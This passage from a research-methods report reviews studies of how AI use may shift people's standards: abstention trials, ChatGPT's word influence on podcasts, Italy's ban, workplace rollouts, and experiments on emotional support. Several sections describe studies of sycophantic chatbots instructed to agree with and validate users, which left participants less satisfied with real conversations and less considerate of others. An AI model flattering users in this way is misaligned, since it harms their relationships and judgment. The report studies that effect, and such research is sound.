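Researchers can randomly assign people who already use AI every day to stop using it for a set time. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to do so for one day. The comparison group's day without AI made the two groups' tasks more alike, which was meant to reduce differences in dropout between the groups and any wish among participants to give the researchers the results they expected. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

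Few of these people used AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4 percent of them, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported more social support, more frequent contact in person and, in daily surveys, interacting with more people. They didn't spend significantly more time socializing on average over the period, but the gap between the groups grew as the days went by. The groups did not differ significantly in working time, emotional state or general well-being.

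Some participants' comments suggest how this happened. In 7.7 percent of responses about their social lives, people in the two-week group mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

In a follow-up survey of 442 people two weeks after the abstention ended, the groups still differed in loneliness, by 0.16 standard deviations. All the groups had the same access to AI by then, much as everyone gets the same treatment in Google's last period, but they may not have used it equally. The two-week group reported using AI less than the others did. Logs from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use, though the estimates were imprecise. The lower loneliness could therefore come from a lasting change or from using AI less.

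The main result is fairly fragile. Zhao and colleagues had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.30, three times the effect they found. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, where 74 percent completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 86 percent of the two-week group. The bonus for full abstention was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group, which may explain the difference. Correcting for dropout gave similar estimates, but the corrections only account for differences that the researchers measured.

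The experiment measured well-being and behavior. A person's loneliness depends on how much company she has and how much she thinks she should have, so her score can fall because she sees more people or because she expects less of them. Since the two-week group did see more people, a change of standards isn't needed to explain the result, but nothing in the surveys rules one out. The question would have needed materials that stayed the same from the first survey to the follow-up, such as these:

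| Standard | Anchor item | Sign that the standard has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Good help | A colleague's answer that arrives a day late and leaves out one step | People become more willing to accept it |
| A good friend | Descriptions of a candid friend who replies after two days and an agreeable one who replies at once | People choose the candid friend more often |
| Being understood | A recorded talk in which a listener first misunderstands and then asks a good question | More people say the listener understood |

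The standard for good help is the one most likely to have moved among these participants, since most of them used AI for help. But two weeks may be too short to show whether it did. If a reference point closes 5 percent of the remaining gap each week, it would have moved only about 10 percent of the way back in that time.

### The part that abstention can't reveal

Suppose two years of drafting with AI have lowered the average weight a group gives to voice from 0.60 to 0.46. Researchers then ask a random half of the group to stop for two months. That half's average rises to 0.50, while the other half's stays at 0.46. The estimated effect is the difference between the halves, 0.04. The other 0.10 of the drop remains in both halves, so the comparison doesn't detect it.

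If the whole change had lasted, the two halves would not differ, and a researcher might conclude that AI had never affected anyone's standards. A null result from abstention could have at least three explanations: AI never changed the standard, the change is permanent, or it reverses too slowly for the study to detect.

Taking a tool away can also do more than undo the effects of using it. People may miss the tool, rearrange their days or take pride in managing without it. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the two-week group reported feeling more competent and autonomous than the others only at the follow-up, when they were free to use AI again. That difference is hard to explain as AI's earlier effects wearing off.

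Zhao and colleagues also found that abstention reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily hours of use made no difference. Account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from latecomers in many ways, so the larger reduction may not mean that longer use leaves more to reverse.

Researchers can measure both parts if they assign exposure first and abstention afterward, as in the common-condition test. This design requires people who don't use AI yet. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abstention experiments may be increasingly needed as such people become scarcer.

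### Noncompliance and the cost of going without

Many people don't do what a study assigns. Among people who completed the AI experiment's final survey, 81 percent of the two-week group had abstained throughout, compared with 92 percent of the one-day group. In the Facebook study, 170 people had preferred cash to a month of Facebook and had that choice drawn, but only 113 of them stopped using it.

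Leaving out the people who slipped would undo the randomization, so comparing everyone assigned to each group is safer, as with the essay writers who had access to AI. This comparison estimates the effect of being asked to stop, which is usually smaller than the effect of stopping. The calculation from the encouragement design gives a rough correction. If people who slipped got no benefit, and the single day of abstention made no difference, the effect of full abstention on loneliness would be about 0.10 ÷ 0.81 = 0.12 standard deviations. Some who slipped probably did benefit from the days they managed, so 0.12 is likely too high.

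Going without AI can also be a burden for participants. Zhao and colleagues had approval from Stanford University's ethics board and accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. That is reasonable for two weeks, but it excludes the people who depend on AI most, whose standards may have changed most. At the same rate, paying 573 people not to use AI for a year would cost about $1.2 million, eight times the wages for all the judging sessions in the yearlong panel.

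Participants in a study of letters would have to give up much less, since they could keep using AI at work and write only their personal letters unaided. Researchers could exempt people who rely on AI because of a disability or because they are writing in a second language, as long as they do so before random assignment. They could also give everyone in the unaided group the tool at the end of the year, so that the restriction is only temporary. Company holdouts are harder to defend when they make the product worse, because users who get more clickbait for two years without knowing it have not consented as participants in the letter study would have.

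Assigned exposure might change how participants judge writing or friends, most obviously in experiments that give people a flattering AI or have them confide in one. Researchers should tell participants this beforehand, and can do so without naming the direction they expect. Participants can leave at any time, but leaving won't reverse a lasting change.

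## Comparison groups when nobody can be assigned

Most people who use AI today were not assigned to it by a researcher, and nobody can repeat ChatGPT's release with a random half of the world left out. To estimate what would have happened without AI, researchers can look for people, places or even words that AI reached later, less or not at all.

### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control

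Suppose company A gives its staff an AI drafting tool, while companies B and C don't. Every year, researchers have asked staff at all three companies to make blind choices between the same letters, and have used those choices to estimate the average weight each company's staff give to personal voice.

| | Two years before | One year before | Just before the launch | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
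| Company A (AI tool) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Company B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Company C | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Half B, half C | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Difference-in-differences compares changes rather than levels:

effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

After the launch, A fell by 0.07 and B didn't change, so comparing A with B gives an effect of −0.07. C fell by 0.04, so comparing A with C gives an effect of only −0.03.

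The comparison assumes that, without the tool, A would have changed by the same amount as the comparison company. This assumption, known as parallel trends, allows the companies to start at different levels. The earlier years make it doubtful for both B and C, since A had been falling by 0.02 a year while B was steady and C was falling by 0.04. Even matching trends in earlier years would not prove the assumption, because a new manager who dislikes chatty letters could have arrived at A in the same month as the tool.

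In synthetic control, the researcher builds a better comparison by mixing several unexposed groups, in proportions chosen so that the mixture follows the exposed group as closely as possible before the launch. Here an equal mixture of B and C matches A exactly in all three earlier measurements. A year after the launch, the mixture is at 0.56 and A is at 0.51, so the estimated effect is −0.05.

The method assumes that a mixture that followed A before the launch would have kept following it without the launch. A match on only three earlier measurements could be luck, so a long history makes the assumption more believable. Both methods also assume that the tool did not affect the comparison groups, which is hard to guarantee with AI.

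### ChatGPT's favorite words in podcasts

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) applied synthetic control to words instead of companies. They studied speech because people can't paste AI-written sentences into an unscripted conversation.

The current version of the study starts from 1,407,131 English-language podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. The researchers transcribed the 931,450 that contained real dialogue. They then kept the 824,634 that sounded unscripted, using an audio classifier trained on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and filler words. The classifier was about 90 percent accurate.

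To find the words that ChatGPT favors, the researchers had three of its early models revise scientific abstracts and measured which words became more common. "Delve" ranked first. For each word, they then built a comparison series from other words whose use had followed the same trend in the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They excluded words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely, as well as the 20 words closest in meaning, since people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less.

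The comparison series for "delve" consists mostly of "arc" (24 percent), "dose" (20), "convey" (16), "trauma" (12) and "Mars" (11). These words have little in common with "delve" except that their use, weighted in these proportions, had followed the same course.

The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below the comparison series, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

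| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Sample from all topics | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The early rise is clear only in science and technology, and the sample from all topics shows no reliable increase.

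The researchers also examined the 36 words, out of 3,535, that ChatGPT favors most. In science and technology podcasts, growth in the use of 28 of them sped up after the release, 13 by more than statistical uncertainty could easily explain. Growth slowed for the other eight, clearly so for two. On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7 percent a year faster relative to their comparison series than it had before the release. At its peak, use of a typical word was about 50 percent above the comparison, but the peak is by definition where the gap is largest.

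### Tests for chance

A word's use can drift away from its comparison series by chance. To see how often this happens, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 100 words in the pool for "delve", as if ChatGPT had favored that word instead. For each word, they compared how well the comparison series fitted before and after ChatGPT's release. The fit worsened most for "delve", which gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.010. This is the lowest value the test can produce with 101 words.

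They also pretended that ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. The words ChatGPT favors most accelerated more at the real release date than at any of these false ones (p = 0.034). When they shuffled the scores for how much ChatGPT favors each word, the real acceleration was more than twice the upper limit of what chance usually produced. Removing "delve" made little difference to this result, and removing the ten shows that used "delve" most left its rise intact.

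The choice of words to test matters as much as these checks. Words such as "pandemic" and "vaccine" declined the most steeply of any words, while "gpu" and "python" became more common as interest in machine learning grew. A researcher who had looked for any word whose frequency changed after November 2022 would have found many unrelated to ChatGPT's style.

The remaining weakness is that ChatGPT may have changed the use of the comparison words too. This makes the size of the effect less certain, but it probably would not explain why the words ChatGPT favors most rose relative to words it treats neutrally. The finding may also be limited to certain speakers. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a rise in AI-associated words in unscripted podcast speech too, but the shows were mostly about technology and science. The paper notes that rural sermons would likely show no noticeable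 change.

### From words to standards

The podcast study is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people talk. It is much weaker evidence about what they consider good writing or speech, since people can pick up a word without admiring it. The study also did not follow the same speakers over time, so some of the change could come from new guests and hosts.

An experiment in the same paper does follow individuals, though only for one session. The researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a given word 58 percent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23 percent if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's choice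 of words.

Participants then said which of the two words they would prefer for each picture, and picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time. Stating a preference comes closer to making a judgment, but the synonyms were deliberately neutral, and "mug" may have come to mind more easily a few minutes after the game. A better test of standards would be to show people two versions of a paragraph, one with "delve" and one with "explore", and ask which is better written. The same people would have to choose before and after months of exposure.

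The later fall in the use of "delve" is more suggestive, though as ambiguous as the word's decline in CHI papers. Yakura and colleagues think speakers were avoiding an AI word. If so, not sounding like AI may have become part of some people's idea of good speech, which would be reconceptualization. But speakers may also have been hearing the word less. When GPT-3.5 revised abstracts, it raised the odds that "delve" appeared about 380-fold, whereas GPT-5 lowered them below the human level.

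This design would be hard to copy directly for standards. The researchers had almost six years of monthly data from before ChatGPT because people had published podcasts for other reasons, but hardly anyone publishes monthly choices between letters.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, several research teams have used it for difference-in-differences studies.

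The first results on Italy's ChatGPT ban differed. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records of more than 8,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. In the first two business days of the ban, Italian developers with an organizational affiliation became about 50 percent less likely to publish a finished version of their software, compared with developers in Austria and France. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that analysis with one that covered over 36,000 users, measured output more broadly, and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect on output, though less experienced Italian users became slightly more productive.

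In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over about four months instead of two weeks, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent. These estimates come from the same ban, so a reader who saw only one of them would think the answer was more settled than it is. That is another reason to choose the measure, sample and period before seeing any results.

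Comparisons based on the ban probably underestimate any effect of AI, because people in Italy could still use it. Searches for virtual private networks, which can get around such a block, jumped there within days, and other AI tools stayed available. The ban also began just before Easter, so the holiday could have affected the results. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for the same pattern in the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, and did not find it.

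Other studies have used the ban to examine different outcomes. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, found that access to ChatGPT led people to write more hotel reviews on desktop devices. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Neither outcome shows how people judge a review or a letter.

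Even if someone had measured standards in Italy, the ban came too early and ended too soon for much change to show. Suppose that prolonged AI use eventually lowers the weight of voice by 0.14, and a person's standard closes 5 percent of the remaining gap each week. The standard of someone who had used ChatGPT since its release would have shifted by about 0.08 when the ban began, and recovered by about 0.015 by the time the ban ended. If one Italian in ten had used ChatGPT that much, the national average would have moved by 0.0015 during the ban.

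### Rollouts at work and in schools

Employers often introduce a tool to one team after another, which lets researchers compare people who have it with colleagues who don't have it yet. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) used such a rollout to study 5,172 customer support agents at a large software firm. The AI suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Access raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average.

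In the same study, agents at every skill level followed more of the AI's suggestions over the months. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as the others, although the quality of their conversations fell slightly. These agents' cutpoint for an acceptable reply may have dropped, or they may have grown to trust the AI, or found it less tiring to accept an adequate suggestion than to write a better one. To find out, the firm could have asked them to judge the same stored replies before the rollout and every few months afterward.

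The most likely bias in a rollout comes from how managers choose who goes first. If they start with the most enthusiastic or most troubled teams, those teams may have been changing anyway. In a school district, the schools that volunteer for an AI tutor may also be changing how they teach writing. Colleagues and pupils still waiting for the tool will also see the work of those who already have it.

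Slow change creates another problem when early teams serve as the comparison for late ones. Suppose the tool lowers the weight of voice by 0.05 in the first year and 0.04 in the second, and nothing else changes. In the year the late team gets the tool, its weight falls by 0.05 while the early team's falls by another 0.04. Subtracting the early team's change from the late team's gives an effect of −0.01, though the true first-year effect is −0.05. Researchers should therefore compare new users only with people who don't have the tool yet, but once the rollout is complete, nobody is left to compare them with.

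### Outages

An outage briefly forces people who are used to an AI service to work without it. The support agents' AI sometimes went down for minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the agents' chat times during these outages with their chat times before they had the AI. Even without the AI, agents were still 15 to 25 percent faster. The gain was larger after three months of exposure than after one, and it appeared only among agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start.

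This resembles a common-condition test because an effect of past use remained when the AI was down. But some outages did not affect every agent, so conditions were not identical. The estimates are also imprecise, and customers may have had different problems during outages. Faster chats suggest that the agents had learned a skill, which they could do without changing what they considered a good reply.

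*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses ChatGPT outages to estimate how using AI affected students' grades. The outages changed how easily students could use AI for particular questions, much as a randomly assigned offer would. This works only if outages are unrelated to who is studying at the time. If the service fails mostly at busy hours, the outages will mostly affect students who work then.

Most AI outages are too short to reverse a change in people's standards, but an employer could still use them for testing by having staff judge the same few texts whenever the AI was down. A planned break gives more time. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models. People can record in a diary what they miss about the models, but not a shift in their standards that they haven't noticed.

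### People who never use AI

Nonusers are an imperfect comparison group because people who avoid AI may have cared more about personal voice to begin with. Difference-in-differences removes that initial gap, but not a difference in trends, such as nonusers growing fonder of handwritten letters while users grow less patient with them. Researchers can match users and nonusers on age, education and how much they write, but not on traits they haven't measured.

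Nonusers are also scarce where researchers usually recruit. In the experiment on synonyms, which recruited through the online platform Prolific, only 21 of the 496 participants said they had never used a chatbot or were unsure. At that rate, finding 573 nonusers, enough for one group in the yearlong monthly panel, would require screening about 13,500 people. Recruiting from the general population would be easier, since around half of US adults still don't use chatbots. The same shortage makes it harder to build a statistical model that predicts what a user would have preferred without AI, because the model has to be trained on the judgments of people without exposure.

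### When nonusers read AI text too

A person can avoid AI and still read what other people produce with it. Because of this contamination, nonusers no longer show what standards would be like without AI.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI-writing detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026. They found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of all the pages and on 35 percent of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. In samples from early 2026, the share was 9.4 percent on .com sites but only about 1 percent on .edu and .gov sites, so people's exposure to AI writing depends on what they read.

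The 35 percent is less certain than the 10 percent because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. These pages are not a random subset of the web, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* However, a study of newly published websites by Dolezal and colleagues also found 35 percent. The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which must have been false alarms. Neither percentage measures how much AI text people read, because a popular page counts the same as one that nobody visits, and the sample leaves out private messages.

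To see how contamination affects a comparison, suppose that every 10 percentage points of AI text in a person's reading lower the weight that person gives to voice by 0.02 over a year. Suppose also that AI text, including the drafts they request, makes up 70 percent of what users read.

| AI text in nonusers' reading | Change in nonusers | Change in users | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
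| None | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 10% | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| 35% | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| 70% | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.00 |

AI has the same effect on users in every row, but the measured difference between groups is half that effect in the third row and zero in the last. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so a study that needed 573 people per group would need about 2,300.

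The table assumes that twice as much AI text has twice the effect. If a little were enough to produce the full shift, the difference would vanish even if AI text made up only 10 percent of what nonusers read. Contamination can also make the effect on users look larger than it is. If nonusers grew tired of AI prose and their weight for voice rose by 0.03, the difference would be −0.17.

Random assignment doesn't create a comparison group unexposed to AI text, because people in the unaided group read the same web and get messages from the same friends. A trial can still measure the effect of drafting with AI oneself when AI text is already widespread, but not the effect of that text on everyone. Assigning whole offices or circles of friends to the same group would reduce contamination from close contacts, though not from the web.

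Researchers can also measure exposure instead of treating nonusers as unexposed. With participants' consent, a browser extension could estimate how much AI text each person reads. Researchers could then check whether standards shift more among nonusers who read more of it. However, people choose what they read, so this comparison is still subject to selection bias.

If people's expectations of friends also depend on the relationships of others like them, as in Rusbult's account, then hearing about other people's chatbots could contaminate those expectations, and no detector would register that exposure.

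### Judgments from before late 2022

Judgments recorded before ChatGPT existed are evidence of earlier standards that it could not have influenced. If researchers still have the judgments and the texts, they can ask people to judge the same texts again. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's 2012 contest in automated essay scoring left an archive of scored student essays. Yakura and colleagues used 10,000 of these essays to study ChatGPT's word preferences. Graders today could also score them again by the original rules.

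Suppose that in archived choices from 2021, the average weight on voice was 0.60. Researchers repeat the same choices now and find 0.46 among AI users and 0.53 among nonusers, as in the third row of the table above. The two groups differ by 0.07. Compared with the archive, however, the weight has fallen by 0.14 among users and by 0.07 among nonusers. The difference between the groups could not reveal either change on its own.

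But the archive can't separate the effect of AI from other changes since 2021. Schools may have changed how they teach writing, and people may have got used to shorter messages for other reasons. If these causes explain a fall of 0.03 in both groups, AI has lowered users' weight by 0.11 rather than 0.14. The two comparisons put the effect on users between 0.07 and 0.14, but only if the groups started alike, would have changed alike without AI, and were moved in the same direction by every cause, including AI. If nonusers had reacted against AI prose, for instance, the true effect could lie outside that range.

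Choosing the judges is also difficult. The original judges are older now and may remember some of the texts, but if new judges replace them, any difference in grades may come from the change of judges. The task has also changed permanently. Graders in 2012 had no reason to worry about chatbots, while graders today may mark down a tidy essay because they suspect that a chatbot wrote it. Telling them that every essay dates from 2012 should remove the suspicion, but they may then grade more leniently because the work is old.

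An archive with judgments from two earlier dates is more useful than one with judgments from a single date. If the average weight of voice had already fallen from 0.64 in 2011 to 0.60 in 2021, that trend alone would bring it to 0.58 by 2026, and only a fall below 0.58 would need a new explanation.

Researchers can also use the podcast study's approach and compare features instead of people. They could predict in advance which features AI writing has made more common, such as polish, and which it has hardly affected, such as whether a story is set in the writer's hometown. If judges have changed how they weight the first kind but not the second, a general change in how people read becomes a less likely explanation. Another influence that favors polish, such as a change in what schools reward, could still produce the same pattern.

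## What the experiments on friendship and being understood show

Old judgments of friends are much harder to find than old judgments of essays. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 provide the best evidence on whether AI changes what people expect of one another. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation with an AI, then asked them about the people in their lives or whom they would confide in next. Both teams found changes within a month, but neither had participants judge the same friend's reply twice, so it is hard to tell whether their standards changed.

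### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 3,075 people. They compared a sycophantic AI, instructed to agree with users and support their views, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Both ran on the same 2024 version of GPT-4o. A second pass through the model removed any remaining validating language from the neutral AI's responses.

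In the first study, 228 people rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them in a personal situation. Some rated support from a person close to them and others rated support from an AI. Understanding and care mattered 0.77 standard deviations more from a person than from an AI, and validation mattered 0.64 standard deviations more. Practical advice mattered about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic AI or the neutral one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated it higher on understanding and validation, but not on practical advice.

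In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, talked to one of the AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person about the same situation would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected being understood to take more effort (d = 0.18, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations). The effect is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to the sycophantic AI would expect more effort about 55 percent of the time.

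These participants also felt more strongly that they had already talked the situation through enough (d = 0.26). That could explain the first result without any change in their standards, since going over a subject again is tiring when you feel finished with it. And they answered right after an easy conversation, when almost any other conversation might seem tiring by comparison.

The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Three groups had 12 conversations each with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or "challenging" (it questioned their views), depending on the group. A fourth group used no AI in the study. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. Results given in points are on seven-point scales.

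| Measure | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | 0.20 lower |
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the AI | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 smaller |
| How much more inclined people were to seek advice from those close to them than from the AI | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 smaller |
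| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 lower |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference | 0.03 lower |

### Whether the bar for people rose

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when an AI makes people feel understood without any work on their part, they come to expect more of other people too. In this report's terms, that would be recalibration.

The lower satisfaction fits the idea that people had become stricter about what counts as being understood. But in that case they should also have said that other people understood them less, and those ratings barely differed. The reported p-value (0.295) implies that the difference plausibly lies between a fall of 0.23 standard deviations and a rise of 0.07. So the ratings could have fallen as much as satisfaction did, but the study gives no clear evidence that they fell.

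The narrower gap in feeling understood doesn't show that participants' standards rose either. The gap is the rating for people minus the rating for the AI, and it shrank mostly because participants rated the sycophantic AI higher. A person can find that a chatbot also makes them feel understood without expecting more of their friends.

The researchers base their reading mainly on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The gap accounted for 41 percent of the effect on satisfaction, while feeling understood by the AI did not by itself account for the effect. They conclude that satisfaction fell because of how close the AI came to the people in participants' lives.

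The same result could arise even if feeling understood by the AI has no influence on people's satisfaction with their social lives. People who feel understood by their friends are probably more satisfied, whichever AI they talk to. The gap is the difference between how understood people feel by their friends and by the AI, so it will predict satisfaction through the friend rating alone. The sycophantic AI narrows the gap by raising the AI rating, and the analysis then shows an apparent path from the AI through the gap to satisfaction. A better check would be to compare people who feel equally understood by their friends and see whether those who feel more understood by the AI are less satisfied.

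The weight people give to different qualities of a conversation may also have changed. If ease now matters more to them, they could feel as understood by their friends as before and still enjoy talking to them less. The first study's questions about what kinds of support matter come close to measuring these weights. Asking them both before and after the three weeks, with a question about ease added, would have given some evidence of a change, though only from what people can report about themselves.

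### Worse conversations, harsher ratings or a better comparison group

Satisfaction may have fallen because participants' conversations with other people really got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user, and that people who received it intended more strongly to follow it than people in the other AI groups did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 people in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. If an AI tells someone for three weeks that she was right, she may have more tense evenings with her partner, and her lower rating of those evenings would be accurate.

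Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of this explanation in an additional study with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had used the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more or consider their perspective less than those who had used the neutral AI. This makes it less likely that participants came away resenting their friends. But the study doesn't show what 12 conversations would do, and friendships can suffer without anyone being blamed. For example, a woman who has already talked a problem through with an AI may bring her sister only small talk, and could get less out of their time together even if they spend as many hours together as before.

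It is harder to rule out that people used the rating scale differently. The sycophantic group repeatedly rated a very affirming conversation partner, which may have made ordinary conversations look worse by comparison. Similarly, listeners rated one computer voice more than a point lower when they heard it only among the best voices. People probably did not start giving lower ratings in general, because their ratings of how well others understood them hardly changed. But a contrast that affected only the satisfaction question could produce a difference of 0.19 points, and the effect might disappear once people stopped rating an AI.

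Two other explanations look weaker. Participants didn't know which condition they were in, so they would have found it hard to give the answer the researchers expected. Low mood is also an unlikely cause, because well-being didn't differ between the AI groups and people felt better after talking to the sycophantic AI than to the neutral one. Chance is harder to dismiss. The adjusted p-value for satisfaction was 0.022, but the researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated.

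The evidence is weakest in comparing AI users with people who used no AI. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers measured satisfaction in the surveys during the three weeks, so the difference between 5.51 and 5.70 compares only the two AIs. The sycophantic AI may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral AI may have raised it, for example by helping people see the other side of a quarrel. The researchers did compare well-being across all the groups, and AI users did slightly better than people without AI. Ibrahim and colleagues call this result only suggestive, and the group without AI had no activity to match the 12 conversations.

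### An early shift and a slow one

The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and lasted through all three weeks, as one would expect if people quickly learned that their assigned AI was pleasant to talk to and kept thinking so. An adapting standard can also change fastest at the start, but it should keep changing for a while. This early, steady difference is therefore more likely to be an immediate reaction to the AI than the beginning of a slow change.

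Three weeks is also a short time for a slow change in satisfaction to show up. A reference point that closes 5 percent of the remaining gap each week would close only about 14 percent of the original gap in that time. If such a process caused the whole 0.19-point difference, the difference would eventually grow to about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. Either adaptation is much faster than that, or most of the difference has another cause. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

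People in both the sycophantic and the neutral groups did gradually come to feel a little more understood by their AI over the sessions, and this feeling rose faster in the sycophantic group. The AI can't have come to know them better, because the researchers reset the chat history after each conversation. People's ratings of how helpful the conversations were and how good they felt afterward stayed flat or declined slightly, so participants weren't just giving higher ratings on everything.

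This may be the closest these studies come to showing people judge the same thing differently over time. Perhaps people came to need less from a conversation before they would say the AI had understood them, which would be recalibration in the AI's favor. But each conversation was new, as on Chatbot Arena, and people may have learned to explain themselves better or chosen easier topics. The roughly 16 percent of AI users who didn't finish may also have felt less understood than those who did. To test whether standards had changed, the researchers could have shown participants the same saved conversation in the first and last weeks and asked each time how well the AI had understood the person in it.

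People also like being agreed with when they can compare AIs. In the fifth study, 500 people briefly tried all three AIs without labels, and 54.6 percent said they would most want to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A few minutes with an unfamiliar AI can't show whether people's standards have changed. These people may always have counted agreement as part of being understood, in which case the AI met a standard they already had.

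### Twenty-eight days of personal conversations

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people about their choices rather than their satisfaction. In their longest study, a trial conducted with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues".

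| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Change in points | Chose a human, before and after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 |

Everyone in the trial used AI, so the non-personal group serves as the comparison. Subtracting that group's changes leaves a rise of 12.8 points in choosing AI and a fall of 8.8 points in choosing a human. The non-personal group also used ChatGPT for a month and answered the same question twice, so neither can explain these differences.

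But the groups already differed before the trial, when 31.6 percent of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would produce a gap that large between two given groups only about once in a thousand tries. The exclusions may explain the gap. The analysis left out 1,558 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, including 644 who had missed too many daily tasks and 535 who had not completed the first or last survey. People who dislike discussing their problems with a machine had more reason to give up if they were in the personal group.

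Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial choice of AI, and the differences remained, but this adjustment can't correct for who left the study. If people who found the personal conversations disappointing were more likely to leave, those who stayed would show a larger shift toward AI than the full group would have.

The fall in choosing a human is the more interesting result for standards, because participants could select several options and so could add AI without dropping humans. If someone only learns that a chatbot is a better listener than she thought, we might expect her to tick both boxes. But many people may have named just their favorite. In the personal group, the gain for AI and the loss for humans were nearly equal, as they would be if people had simply switched from one to the other. At the end, 72 percent of that group still chose a human.

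### How new beliefs could explain the choices

A man who tries confiding in a chatbot may find it kinder than he expected. If he then chooses it more often, he has changed his mind about the chatbot, but he may still judge listeners by the same standard. Comparing the topic groups can't distinguish this from a change in his standard, because non-personal conversations would teach him little about the chatbot as a confidant and do little to change what he expects from a confidant.

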